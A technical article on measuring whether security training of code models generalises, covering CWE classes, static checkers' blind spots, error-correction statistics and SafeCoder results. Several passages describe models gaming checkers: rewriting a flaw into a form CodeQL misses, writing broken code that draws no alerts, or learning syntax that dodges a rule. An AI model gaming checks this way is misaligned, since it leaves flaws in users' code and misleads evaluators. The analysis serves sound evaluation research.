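# Measuring whether security training of code models generalises beyond the patterns it was trained on

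## Vulnerability classes, code patterns and the checkers that look for them

Security training is any change to a code model's weights meant to make the code it writes more secure. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, ran security tests on working programs generated by models. Between 24% and 60% of the programs from open-weight models failed, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model fails such tests less often after security training, it may have learned to avoid a kind of flaw in general, or only the few ways of writing that flaw that appeared in its training data.

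Testing whether a model has learned to avoid a kind of flaw or only certain ways of writing it requires test programs unlike the training programs, and a way to check them for flaws. To limit costs, evaluators often use a checker, a static analyzer that reads source code without running it and flags whatever matches its rules. Checkers raise the same problem, because a rule can also cover a kind of flaw or only certain ways of writing it.

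### One flaw in several forms

Suppose a web application looks up a customer by a name that a visitor has typed, and the program holds that name in the variable `name`. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and a Python programmer could write the query in any of these ways:

```python
# concatenation
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# format string
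cur.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '%s'" % name)

# f-string
cur.execute(f"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '{name}'")

# parameterised query
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The concatenation, the format string and the f-string all produce the same text when the program runs. If the visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after `x` ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. The database receives the condition `name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`, which is true of every row, and returns the whole table. MITRE's *CWE-89* shows the same attack on a C# program. The parameterised query is safe because the program supplies the statement separately from its parameters, as Astral's *hardcoded-sql-expression (S608)* recommends, so the database never reads the visitor's text as SQL.

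A vulnerability class is a kind of security flaw defined by its cause. In SQL injection, the cause is outside text that reaches the database as part of a command. Each concrete way of writing code that contains the flaw is a surface form. String formatting alone produces several, and others look quite different. For example, programmers sometimes move a query into a stored procedure, a routine kept inside the database, to protect against injection. MITRE gives an example of a procedure that concatenates its arguments into a query and is just as vulnerable as the original code, although the application now contains only a harmless-looking call.

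Secure code can also look insecure. In one of MITRE's PHP examples, the program pastes a message number from a cookie into a query. The repair converts the cookie to an integer on the line above and leaves the query line unchanged. A person or program that reads only the query line cannot tell the two versions apart.

### The CWE list

Researchers usually take their vulnerability classes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software and hardware weakness types that the US non-profit MITRE maintains with a community of contributors. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026 according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), contains 956 weaknesses.

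The entries nest. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* distinguishes four levels of abstraction, from "pillar" at the top through "class" and "base" to "variant", which ties a weakness to an individual language, technology or resource. CWE-89 is a base. Below it sits the variant CWE-564, SQL injection through the Java library Hibernate. Its parent depends on which arrangement of the list one consults: CWE-943, on data queries, in the view for researchers, and CWE-74, on injection in general, in a simplified view for labelling published vulnerabilities. (A vulnerability class in the ordinary sense can be an entry at any level, whatever CWE calls that level.)

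CWE entries can also overlap. MITRE describes this as uncommon, and version 5.0 adds an overlap relation for it. People can also disagree about where a flaw belongs. According to a MITRE account of the research view, quoted in the guide Risk Based Prioritization, two CWE team members often classified an issue the same way, but some cases remained ambiguous.

This matters for any claim that a model has generalised to a "new class". A model trained on CWE-89 and tested on its child entry, CWE-564, is being tested on nearly the same flaw under a different number. Entries that are not parent and child can also be closely related. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) studies five CWE entries, of which two are path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside the intended folder) and two are command injection. Splitting those five by number alone could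 put one of two nearly identical entries in the training set and the other in the test set.

### How a checker reaches its verdict

The simplest checkers match syntax. Bandit, an open-source checker for Python, parses a program into an abstract syntax tree, in which every operation, call and string is a node attached to the node that contains it. Bandit's *B608* documents the rule for SQL injection, and the rule's code in Bandit's repository gives the order of the steps:

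1. Take a string and inspect the nodes around it, to see whether the program builds a longer string from it with `+`, `%`, `.format`, `.replace` or an f-string.
2. Look for a call to `execute` or `executemany`, the standard Python commands for running a query, wrapped around the result.
3. Test whether the text resembles an SQL statement.
4. If it does, report an issue, normally with medium confidence where step 2 found a call and low confidence where it did not.

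The rule's developers have to account for each form separately, because different forms are different kinds of node in the syntax tree. Astral's *Implement bandit's 'hardcoded-sql-expressions' S608*, which re-creates the rule for the Python checker Ruff, treats `+` and `%` as binary operations, `.format` as a call and the f-string as a separate node type. Bandit added `.replace` only in version 1.7.7, so an unchanged program that builds its query with `.replace` could pass under the previous release and fail under that one. The documented forms do not include joining a list of strings to build the query.

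A checker's settings also affect which code patterns it counts. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) counted only Bandit alerts with at least medium severity and medium confidence. This is a sensible way to cut noise, but it excludes SQL queries that are built one line before the call to `execute` and stored in a variable, because Bandit gives those alerts low confidence. The same query is counted if it is built inside the call. The threshold also excludes all queries built with `.replace`, since Bandit always gives them low confidence.

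Semgrep, a checker for many languages, also uses rules that match patterns in the syntax of source code, and each rule maps to a CWE entry. Rules that check only syntax ignore where a value comes from. For example, Bandit's documentation lists `"SELECT thing FROM " + tab` as a match, and it would still match if `tab` could only be one of two hard-coded constants.

CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, uses taint tracking to trace where data came from. According to Cao and colleagues, it compiles the program into a relational database and runs queries on it, each for one vulnerability class. A query specifies sources, where untrusted data enters (such as a field of a web request); sinks, where that data can do damage (such as a call that runs a shell command); and barriers, which are cleaning steps or validity checks where tracking stops. CodeQL marks data from a source as tainted and follows it through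 assignments, function calls and operations that derive a new value from it, such as concatenation. If tainted data reaches a sink, CodeQL produces an alert.

This makes the three insecure forms of the customer lookup equivalent, because each has a path from the visitor's request to the text of the query. The parameterised version passes the name as a separate argument, which the database treats as a value.

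A checker that requires both a source and a sink can miss vulnerabilities when the code under test is a fragment. In the GitHub issue *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, filed with the CodeQL project, a user reported that CodeQL had missed an injection in a Python function and attached a Bandit scan for comparison. The reply was that the function, taken alone, only creates and returns a string. Many tests of code models require isolated functions like this one.

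CodeQL also does not analyse the inside of every library function a program calls. For those it doesn't analyse, it relies on hand-written summaries of how taint passes from a function's inputs to its output, and it does not track taint through a call that has no summary. Cao and colleagues give the example of a JavaScript function that inserts a process number into a shell command. CodeQL reports command injection when the function builds the command by concatenation. They then had a language model rewrite the function to put the same pieces in an array and join them with `join(' | ')`. The rewritten function runs the same command and has the same flaw, but CodeQL no longer reports it, because the command-injection query recognises `join` only when the separator is a single space. The path-traversal query recognises it only with an empty separator. Because CodeQL does model `join`, this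 gap is hard to predict from a list of supported functions.

A checker's coverage is the set of vulnerability classes and surface forms that its rules can detect, and a blind spot is an insecure form that it fails to flag. According to MITRE's entry for SQL injection, static analysis may miss custom functions or third-party libraries that run SQL indirectly, and it may raise false alarms when it does not recognise that the program has validated its input properly.

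### Flaws that leave nothing to match

The examples so far all contain dangerous code that a rule could in principle find, but other flaws are things the programmer left out. MITRE's *CWE-862*, the entry for missing authorisation, includes a PHP function that looks up an employee by name. The function uses a prepared statement, and a comment in the code mentions avoiding CWE-89 (SQL injection). But it never checks whether the person making the request is allowed to see employee records, so anyone who can reach the function can read them. A checker for SQL injection would correctly report nothing.

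A checker could instead look for missing checks, for example by requiring every page handler to call a known login function. MITRE rates the effectiveness of automated static analysis here as "limited". Tools can recognise common authorisation idioms, but they have difficulty with custom schemes and raise false alarms on pages that are meant to be public. Whether a check is missing depends on who is supposed to have access to what, which often can't be determined from the code alone.

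Rahman and colleagues describe a case outside authorisation, in which a model hashes a password with SHA-256 but omits the salt, the random value that makes stolen hashes harder to crack. The function still passes its unit test. They regard omission as the dominant pattern among insecure programs that work, and connect it with the fact that the analyzers they tried raised an alert of the right class on only 15% of those programs.

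### What security training changes

Security training can use examples of code with and without flaws, often a vulnerable program and its repair. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, by Dai, Xu and Tao, reports that SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024) both learn from such examples. Preference training also uses pairs, but adjusts the model so that the secure version becomes more probable relative to the insecure one for the same request. In reward training, the model writes programs, a judge scores them, and each update makes high-scoring programs more likely. The judge can be a checker, a set of tests or another model. Models can also be trained on security reasoning, which consists of written explanations of where untrusted data goes and what could happen to it. Each method allows different shortcuts. Two versions of a program may differ by only a dozen characters, and a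 model can do well in training by learning those characters. A checker gives the same reward whether the model repairs a flaw or moves it where the checker can't detect it. Reasoning names the cause of the flaw, so there is some reason to expect wider transfer, although a model may learn to write explanations that its code doesn't follow. Techniques that only rewrite the prompt or constrain generation, such as PromSec and CodeGuard+, are not security training because they don't change the model's weights.

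### Four distances between training and test

Suppose a model is trained on Python programs that build SQL queries by concatenation, each paired with a repaired version that uses a parameterised query. Experimenters can then test the model on code that differs from the training data to varying degrees.

The test closest to training uses a new task with the same form. For example, a model trained on a login page is asked to write a product search, where the untrained model tends to build the query by concatenating strings. If the trained model passes, it has not merely memorised answers to particular requests, but it may have learned only a very narrow rule, such as never to put a plus sign after a `SELECT` string.

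A held-out form test stays within the vulnerability class but changes the form. For example, the experimenter might supply a half-finished program whose existing queries all use f-strings, when no f-string appeared in training. Passing shows that the model learned more than one piece of syntax. It does not show that the model understands the cause of the flaw, because placeholders fix most forms of SQL injection, and a model that has learned to write them every time will pass. Forms that placeholders cannot fix are a harder test. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name, so a page that lets visitors choose how to sort a table needs a list of permitted names instead. The checker's rules must also cover the new form, since otherwise a clean result is not evidence that the code is safe.

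In a held-out class test, the security training contains no examples of the vulnerability class being tested. Command injection would be a mild test after training on SQL injection, since in both cases an interpreter executes text from outside the program. Missing authorisation does not share this mechanism, so improvement there would suggest a more general attention to security. But the result would not show what the model had learned, which could be a general caution that makes programs shorter and drops risky features along with useful ones. The model also has to be compared with itself before security training, because the ordinary code it first learned from will have included nearly every well-known class.

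Success in a new language, such as PHP or Java, would show that what the model learned does not depend on Python's own vocabulary. It would be weaker evidence that the model can handle new forms of a vulnerability, since a concatenated query and its standard fix look much the same in PHP as in Python. Changing the language also usually means changing the checker or its rules. Bandit analyses only Python, and CodeQL uses different library summaries for JavaScript and Python, so a difference in results between two languages reflects both the model's behaviour and what each set of rules can detect.

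The four kinds of generalisation are not ordered by difficulty. A model could apply the secure coding practices it learned to a new language, yet fail on an unfamiliar form of a vulnerability in the language it was trained on.

### Recall, precision and the secure-and-functional rate

Every such test needs an oracle, the source of the final verdict on whether a program is secure. The oracle may be a checker, a human reviewer, a model acting as judge, or an attack run against the program. An oracle that is better than the checker can be used to grade the checker.

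Lunghi and colleagues define the two usual measures of a checker: recall, the share of insecure programs that it flags, and precision, the share of flagged programs that are insecure. For example, if 40 out of 100 programs are insecure and a checker flags 30, of which 24 are insecure, its recall is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and its precision is 24 out of 30, or 80%.

Precision of 80% is informative when 40% of programs are insecure but worthless when 80% are, because flagging programs at random would then be just as precise. Recall depends on what counts as a hit. Lunghi and colleagues count a program as flagged if it draws any alert, whereas the 15% recall that Rahman and colleagues report requires an alert of the matching CWE class. Recall also varies with the mix of surface forms in the programs, so it can change when training changes the forms a model tends to write.

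The secure-and-functional rate is the share of all generated programs that both do the task and pass the security oracle. It includes both conditions because even an empty program has no security flaws. Dai and colleagues observed a similar problem in existing techniques, which sometimes removed the intended behaviour along with the vulnerable code, or produced irrelevant output. Lunghi and colleagues call the measure the combined rate, and Rahman and colleagues call such programs "secure and working". The related Secure-Pass@k measures the percentage of generated snippets that pass every unit test and contain no vulnerability.

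Dai and colleagues find that too strict, since a nearly correct program can still be useful, and propose a version with partial credit:

SAFE@k = (1/k) · Σ secureᵢ · (e^(pᵢ) − 1) / (e − 1)

The sum runs over k generated programs, secureᵢ is 1 if program i has no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the share of unit tests it passes. A secure program that passes half its tests scores about 0.38, and one that passes none scores 0.

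The secure-and-functional rate is a share of all programs, including those that don't work, so it can fall even when a larger share of the working programs is secure. If 80 of 100 programs work before training and 50 of those are secure, the rate is 50%. If 50 of 100 work after training and 40 of those are secure, the rate falls to 40%, although the secure share of working programs rises from 62.5% to 80%.

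## How a checker's blind spots distort a measured improvement

Evaluators who use a checker as the oracle usually compare the share of programs it flags before and after security training, but they want to know the share that is insecure. The two shares differ because a checker misses some insecure programs and flags some secure ones, and security training can change how often it makes either error.

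### The flagged rate

Let p be the true insecure rate, r the checker's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, which is the share of secure programs that it flags. A share p of all programs are insecure, and the checker flags a fraction r of those. The remaining 1 − p are secure, and the checker flags a fraction f of those. The flagged rate q is therefore:

q = rp + f(1 − p)

For example, a checker with 60% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 30% of programs if 40% were insecure. Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests, calling r the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

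If the checker never raises a false alarm, f is zero and q = rp. With subscript 0 for before training and 1 for after, the reported relative reduction is:

1 − q₁/q₀ = 1 − (r₁/r₀)(p₁/p₀)

The true reduction is 1 − p₁/p₀, where p₀ and p₁ are the rates of insecure programs before and after training. If the model still writes some insecure programs after training, the measured reduction equals the true one only when the checker's recall is unchanged (r₁ = r₀). Even a checker that finds only one insecure program in ten, both before and after, gives the right relative reduction, though it understates both rates tenfold.

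*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* (Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues, 2023) simulated how imperfect tests distort estimates of vaccine effectiveness, which is also a relative reduction. With no false positives and equal sensitivity in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the estimated odds ratio was only 1% to 3% too high. When the test detected 97.5% of infections in vaccinated people but 92.5% in unvaccinated people, the estimated odds ratio was 9% too high, which makes the vaccine look worse than it is. Swapping the two sensitivities made the odds ratio 4% too low.

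Recall can change much more than this in tests of code models. If form i accounts for a share wᵢ of the insecure programs, and the checker flags a fraction rᵢ of the programs in that form, then overall recall is r = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Training can change the shares wᵢ, and therefore r, while the checker's rules stay the same.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a model writes 100 programs before training and 100 after. The checker flags every insecure program its rules cover, misses all the others, and raises no false alarms. After training, the model has mostly stopped concatenating strings into SQL queries, but it often joins a list of strings instead, which the rules don't cover.

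| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure, covered form | 36 | 2 |
| Insecure, uncovered form | 4 | 30 |
| Secure | 60 | 68 |
| Flagged by the checker | 36 | 2 |
| Checker's recall | 90% | 6.25% |

The checker reports a fall from 36 to 2, or 94%. The true fall is from 40 to 32, or 20%. Most of the apparent improvement comes from a drop in the checker's recall, from 90% to about 6%. The model can cause this drop by learning a rule about syntax that happens to match the checker's rule, without learning anything about the checker itself.

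The error can also hide a real improvement. Suppose 40 programs are insecure before training, 6 in a form the checker covers and 34 in a form it doesn't, and that after training the numbers are 6 and 4. The checker flags 6 programs each time and reports no change, although the number of insecure programs has fallen by 75%, from 40 to 10. If 8 of the remaining 10 were in a covered form and 2 in an uncovered form, the checker would report a one-third increase in insecure programs, from 6 to 8. A researcher choosing between training methods on these results would reject this one in favour of the method in the table.

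### Held-out forms that the checker does not cover

The checker may have no rule for any of the forms in a held-out form test. Recall is then zero, and if there are no false alarms, the flagged rate is zero for every value of p. A model that has learned to avoid the flaw gets the same result as one that writes it in every program, so the result is not evidence that training generalised or that it failed to. The flagged rate was also zero before training, so no improvement could have lowered it.

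False alarms make the result misleading as well as uninformative. A checker with zero recall flags only secure programs, so the flagged rate, q = f(1 − p), rises as the code becomes more secure. If the false-alarm rate f is 10% and the true insecure rate p falls from 80% to 20%, the flagged rate rises from 2% to 8%.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an example from outside code, an automated quality gate for a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so it could not detect most quality problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero from such a gate cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

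Experimenters can look for this problem before they test any model. They usually write some vulnerable programs in the new forms when they build a held-out form test, and they can run the checker on those programs to see whether it detects the vulnerabilities.

### False alarms

Now suppose that recall and the false-alarm rate are both the same before and after training, but f is above zero. Subtracting the two flagged rates gives q₀ − q₁ = (r − f)(p₀ − p₁), so:

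reported reduction = true reduction × (r − f)p₀/q₀

False alarms make the improvement look smaller if the checker flags insecure programs more often than secure ones. Suppose a checker has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. If the true share of insecure programs falls from 40% to 20%, the measured share falls from 38% to 24%, a reduction of 37% instead of 50%. The effect is stronger when few programs are insecure at the start, because a larger share of the alerts is then false. With the same checker, a true fall from 5% to 2.5% appears as a reduction of only 13%.

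*Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* (Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru, 2022) derives an equivalent formula for medical databases, in which the size of the error depends on the ratio r/f and on the initial rate. In simulations by Eusebi and colleagues, a false-positive rate f of only 1% made the estimated odds ratio between 8% and 38% too high.

False alarms can also cancel out misses, making a checker's total look accurate. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared two checkers with human verdicts on 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. Reviewers found 39% of the programs insecure and Semgrep flagged 40%, but only 65% of its individual verdicts were right. Its recall and precision imply that it flagged about 32% of the secure programs. If training reduced the insecure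 rate from 39% to 10% and the checker's error rates stayed the same, Semgrep would still flag about 34% of programs, so a true reduction of 74% would be measured as about 16%.

All of this assumes that training leaves f unchanged. But a model can learn to avoid harmless code that triggers alerts, such as a query whose table name comes from a fixed list. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are insecure and the checker flags all of them, along with 24 of the 80 secure ones. If training changes only the secure programs, so that the checker flags 4 of them, the total falls from 44 to 24. The measured improvement is 45%, although the same 20 programs are still insecure.

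### Programs that do not parse

A checker generally reports nothing about a program that it cannot parse, so a model can lower its flagged rate by writing broken code. Lunghi and colleagues tested FDSP, a method that gives a model the checker's report and has it repair the program until the alerts stop. With Semgrep as the checker and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B as the model, the flagged rate fell from 74.0% to 1.4%. However, the programs without alerts included 52.0% of all final programs that were broken and only 46.6% that worked. FDSP does not change the model's weights, but broken code can distort the evaluation of a trained model in the same way.

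Evaluators sometimes exclude programs that don't parse from the denominator. Suppose all 100 programs parse before training and the checker flags 40. After training, 30 programs no longer parse and the checker flags 28 of the other 70. Dividing by 100 gives a flagged rate of 28%, which looks like an improvement. Dividing by 70 gives 40%, so the programs that still parse are no more secure than before.

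Removing the broken programs works here because secure and insecure programs broke at the same rate. If 20 of the 30 broken programs would have been insecure, perhaps because tasks that need risky features are also harder to write, the checker flags 20 of the remaining 70. The flagged rate falls from 40% to 29% although the model has not made any program secure. The secure-and-functional rate avoids having to choose a denominator, but it still requires an oracle that can identify which working programs are secure.

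### Correcting the flagged rate

If r and f are known, the equation for the flagged rate can be solved for the true insecure rate:

p = (q − f)/(r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form for automated judges of language models. To use it, evaluators label a sample of programs by hand, then take r as the share of insecure programs that the checker flags and f as the share of secure programs that it flags.

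In the first invented example, dividing the measured 36% by the checker's recall of 90% gives the true rate before training, 40%. After training, dividing the measured 2% by the same recall gives about 2%, but the true rate is 32%. The reported reduction is still 94%, because dividing both rates by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. Only dividing by the new recall, 6.25%, gives the true rate after training. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, therefore apply the correction separately within each group they compare, using separate error rates unless there is reason to assume they are equal.

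Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that correcting a judge's verdicts on two models with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison less accurate. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers, and used two other language models to judge whether each response was correct. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 13 and 12 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with shared error rates widened those gaps to 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. A checker may likewise not be equally good at judging a code model's output before and after security training.

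Estimating the error rates separately removed the confident wrong answer in Fiedler's experiment, but with one judge the interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. The approximate variance that Edwards and colleagues give for the corrected rate explains why:

Var(p) = [q(1 − q)/n + r(1 − r)p²/m + f(1 − f)(1 − p)²/k] / (r − f)²

Here n is the number of programs scanned, m is the number of hand-labelled insecure programs and k is the number of hand-labelled secure ones. Because the denominator is (r − f)², the standard error grows in proportion to 1/(r − f). In the invented example after training, suppose evaluators scan 100 programs, estimate recall from another 32 insecure ones and, unrealistically, know that f is zero. The corrected insecure rate is then 32%, with a standard error of about 31 percentage points.

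The correction is almost useless when r and f are nearly equal. Figures from Lunghi and colleagues for web applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash imply that Semgrep flagged about 32% of the exploitable working applications and 36% of the others. At those rates, a one-point change in the flagged rate would move the corrected rate by about 30 points.

The correction can also produce a negative insecure rate, which is impossible. This happens when the estimated false-alarm rate is above the flagged rate but below recall. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports negative values for three of the four corrected rates on a dataset of film recommendations, where it estimated specificity from three hand-labelled items.

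*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for some of this uncertainty by resampling both the data and the estimated error rates 10,000 times. It also acknowledges its assumption that error rates measured on one kind of data apply to another, which resampling cannot test.

To re-estimate recall after training, evaluators have to label programs from the trained model. If they choose those programs at random, the labels already give a direct estimate of the insecure rate, and the checker is useful only for making that estimate more precise with information from unlabelled programs. PPI++, an alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction, uses the checker in this way. It starts from the insecure rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the checker's flagged rates on unlabelled and labelled programs. When the checker is uninformative, PPI++ gives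 the adjustment little weight and relies on the human labels. Fiedler found it the most consistently well-behaved of the methods he tried, although it overstated Gemma's lead on the biology questions.

### Auditing the programs without alerts

Evaluators often check alerts by hand and discard the false ones. Tony and colleagues did this with warnings from Bandit and CodeQL, according to Firouzi and Ghafari. Such a review removes false alarms but doesn't measure recall, because the reviewers never open the programs that contain the missed flaws. In *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, Walter describes the same practice in medicine, where confirmation is usually limited to patients with at least one positive result.

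The remedy is to draw a random sample of the unflagged programs and have people review them. Let u be the share of unflagged programs that are insecure. The true insecure rate is then:

p = q × precision + (1 − q) × u

The audit estimates u directly, so it doesn't require knowing the checker's recall or assuming that recall stayed constant. In the first invented example, 30 of the 98 unflagged programs after training are insecure, so u is about 31%. A random sample of just ten of those 98 would include at least one insecure program about 98% of the time.

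A larger sample is needed to show that u, the share of unflagged programs that are insecure, is small. The chance of finding no flaw in n unflagged programs is about (1 − u)ⁿ. For 60 programs, this drops below 5% once u exceeds about 5%, so if an audit of 60 finds no flaws, the upper bound on u is about 5% at 95% confidence. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts this bound at 3/n, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 programs with no flaws found.

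Suppose the insecure rate before training was 40%, the checker flags 2% of programs afterwards, all correctly, and an audit of 60 unflagged programs finds no flaws. The true rate after training could still be nearly 7%. The evidence would support a reduction of at least 83%, instead of the 95% that comes from comparing 40% with 2%. The rate before training needs an audit too, since the untrained model also writes flaws that the checker misses.

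These bounds assume that reviewers find every flaw in the programs they read. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineering experts to label the same 50 programs as secure or not. The experts agreed on only 33, and one called 30 programs secure while the other called 17 secure. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.361. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations, and in seven of their eight disagreements one person had missed a real defect that the other caught. If reviewers find only half of the flaws, up to about 10% of the unflagged programs could be insecure even when an audit of 60 of them finds no flaws.

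Reviewers may agree more when asked a narrower question. Those in the study by Firouzi and Ghafari decided only whether each program contained the one CWE entry its task targeted, and they reached a kappa of 0.94. The programs and reviewers also differed, so the narrower question may not explain the whole gap in agreement. The narrower audit also does not measure other flaws, which is acceptable in a test of a single vulnerability class, but not if training might have replaced one kind of flaw with another.

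### Adding a second checker

A second checker takes much less work than a human audit, but it is a weaker substitute when both tools tend to miss the same programs. In the data from Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL found 34% of the insecure programs and Semgrep found 54%. Together they found only 58%, because 30% were found by both, so adding CodeQL to Semgrep raised recall by 4 points. If their detections had been independent, both would have found about 18% and at least one would have found about 70%, a gain of 16 points.

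This makes it risky to grade one checker with another. An evaluator who took CodeQL's correct alerts as a sample of insecure programs would find that Semgrep also flagged 88% of them, and might conclude that Semgrep's recall was 88% when it was 54%. The estimate is too high because the flaws that CodeQL finds tend to be easy for Semgrep to find too.

Some of this dependence comes from shared rules. Lunghi and colleagues note that Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the dominant patterns in their tests, including calls to `eval` and shell commands run through `subprocess`, and that the two tools' flagged rates moved together on one benchmark. When a method guided by Semgrep also lowered Bandit's flagged rate, they treated this as weak evidence that the method had generalised. Ruff would add even less to Bandit on SQL injection, since Ruff's rule is a re-creation of Bandit's. Checkers that share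 no rules can still miss the same programs, for example when the flaw is a missing check that neither can infer from the code.

Security training may make the dependence matter more. Among the insecure programs that Semgrep missed in the same data, CodeQL found only about 9%, compared with 34% of insecure programs overall. If a model learns to avoid the forms of flaw that Semgrep detects, and its remaining flaws resemble those Semgrep already missed, CodeQL would probably find closer to 9% than 34% of the programs that are still insecure.

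## Experiments that hold out whole vulnerability classes

In early experiments, Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev tested their method SVEN (2023) on vulnerability classes left out of its training, and later experiments have reused their training data and test tasks. The training data contain 803 vulnerable programs in Python and C/C++, each paired with its repair. They cover nine CWE entries: path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting (putting a visitor's text into a web page where a browser may run it as code), SQL injection, and five memory or arithmetic errors common in C.

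One of the SVEN tests has 12 scenarios covering four CWE entries that are not in the training data. In each scenario, the model completes a partly written program for a small task where a particular flaw is easy to introduce. *DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses adapted versions of these scenarios and lists the four entries as improper input validation (CWE-20), buffer overflow (CWE-119), deserialisation of untrusted data (CWE-502) and incorrect permissions on a critical resource (CWE-732).

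### How SafeCoder works

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which mixes security examples into instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. Each security example has an instruction, a secure program and a vulnerable program that does the same job. In one example, both programs generate an RSA encryption key and differ only in its length, which is 2048 bits in the secure program and 1024 in the vulnerable one.

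SafeCoder compares the two programs token by token (a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or symbol). A mask m is 1 where the programs differ and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

L_sec = −Σ mₜ · log P(token t of the secure program | instruction, earlier tokens)

L_vul = −Σ mₜ · log(1 − P(token t of the vulnerable program | instruction, earlier tokens))

Lowering L_sec makes `2048` more probable at that point in the program, and lowering L_vul makes `1024` less probable. Tokens outside the changes add nothing to either loss, and they make up about 91% of the tokens in the programs that He and colleagues collected. The model therefore learns which token to write at that point, but the example doesn't include the reason, which is that short keys are easier to break.

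Using masks to concentrate training on the changed tokens helped with the trained classes. Without the masks, the share of secure programs fell from 92% to 80% for StarCoder-1B and from 91% to 80% for Phi-2, both small open models. He and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on unseen classes. The masks may help a model learn to avoid the flaws it was trained on while making it less likely to learn anything broader.

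CodeQL selected part of the training data. The collection pipeline started with 145 million changes to public projects on GitHub and had four steps:

1. Filters kept changes whose description contained security keywords and that edited at most 40 lines in two files. About 150,000 remained.
2. CodeQL tried to analyse each project before and after the change, and succeeded for about 25,000.
3. The pipeline kept a change if CodeQL reported a certain type of vulnerability before it and none of that type afterwards. This left 1,211.
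4. After rebalancing and cleaning the data, the researchers had 465 pairs in 23 CWE entries and six languages, and GPT-4 wrote an instruction for each pair.

The researchers added SVEN's 803 pairs, for a total of 1,268 pairs in 25 entries. The 465 new pairs contain only flaws that CodeQL can detect. A repair that changed a flaw into a form CodeQL misses would also have passed step 3, although the researchers removed a few samples where they thought CodeQL was wrong.

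For the main test, He and colleagues used 60 scenarios, adapting 42 from examples in CodeQL's repository and taking 18 from SVEN. The model wrote 100 programs for each scenario. The researchers discarded those that did not parse or compile, and CodeQL checked the rest for the target flaw. CodeQL was therefore involved in the training data, the test tasks and the scoring.

### Trained classes and unseen classes

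To test unseen classes, He and colleagues used another 15 scenarios from SVEN, all in Python, covering ten CWE entries absent from SafeCoder's training data. The table gives the percentage of programs that CodeQL classified as secure. "Without" means the same model after ordinary instruction tuning.

| Model | Trained classes, without | Trained classes, with SafeCoder | Unseen classes, without | Unseen classes, with SafeCoder |
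|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9 | 92.1 | 61.4 | 57.4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6 | 91.2 | 49.3 | 50.4 |
| Phi-2 | 69.9 | 90.9 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 89.6 | 57.7 | 67.4 |

SafeCoder's average gain was 25 points on trained classes and under 2 points on unseen ones. He et al. concluded that it does not generalise strongly across CWE entries.

The vulnerabilities CodeQL misses are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Before security training, CodeQL flagged 37% to 51% of the programs in the unseen classes, so the flagged share had plenty of room to fall.

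Mistral's apparent exception rests on only 15 scenarios, so a change from 0% to 100% secure in a single scenario moves the average by 6.7 points. Changes that large are common with SafeCoder. On the main test, 13 of StarCoder-1B's 60 scenarios went from 0% to at least 99% secure. Mistral's gain of 9.7 points equals about one and a half such changes, and StarCoder's loss of 4 points equals less than one. Having 100 programs per scenario does little to make the average more reliable, because programs written for the same prompt tend to make the same choice.

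An ablation in the same paper provides a second held-out test. For it, He and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B on SVEN's 803 pairs, without the data they had collected themselves, and tested it on all the usual scenarios. Thirty of these scenarios belong to 16 CWE entries that SVEN's data do not cover. The published results for those 30 average 67% secure programs after ordinary instruction tuning and 68% after security training on the nine CWE entries that SVEN covers.

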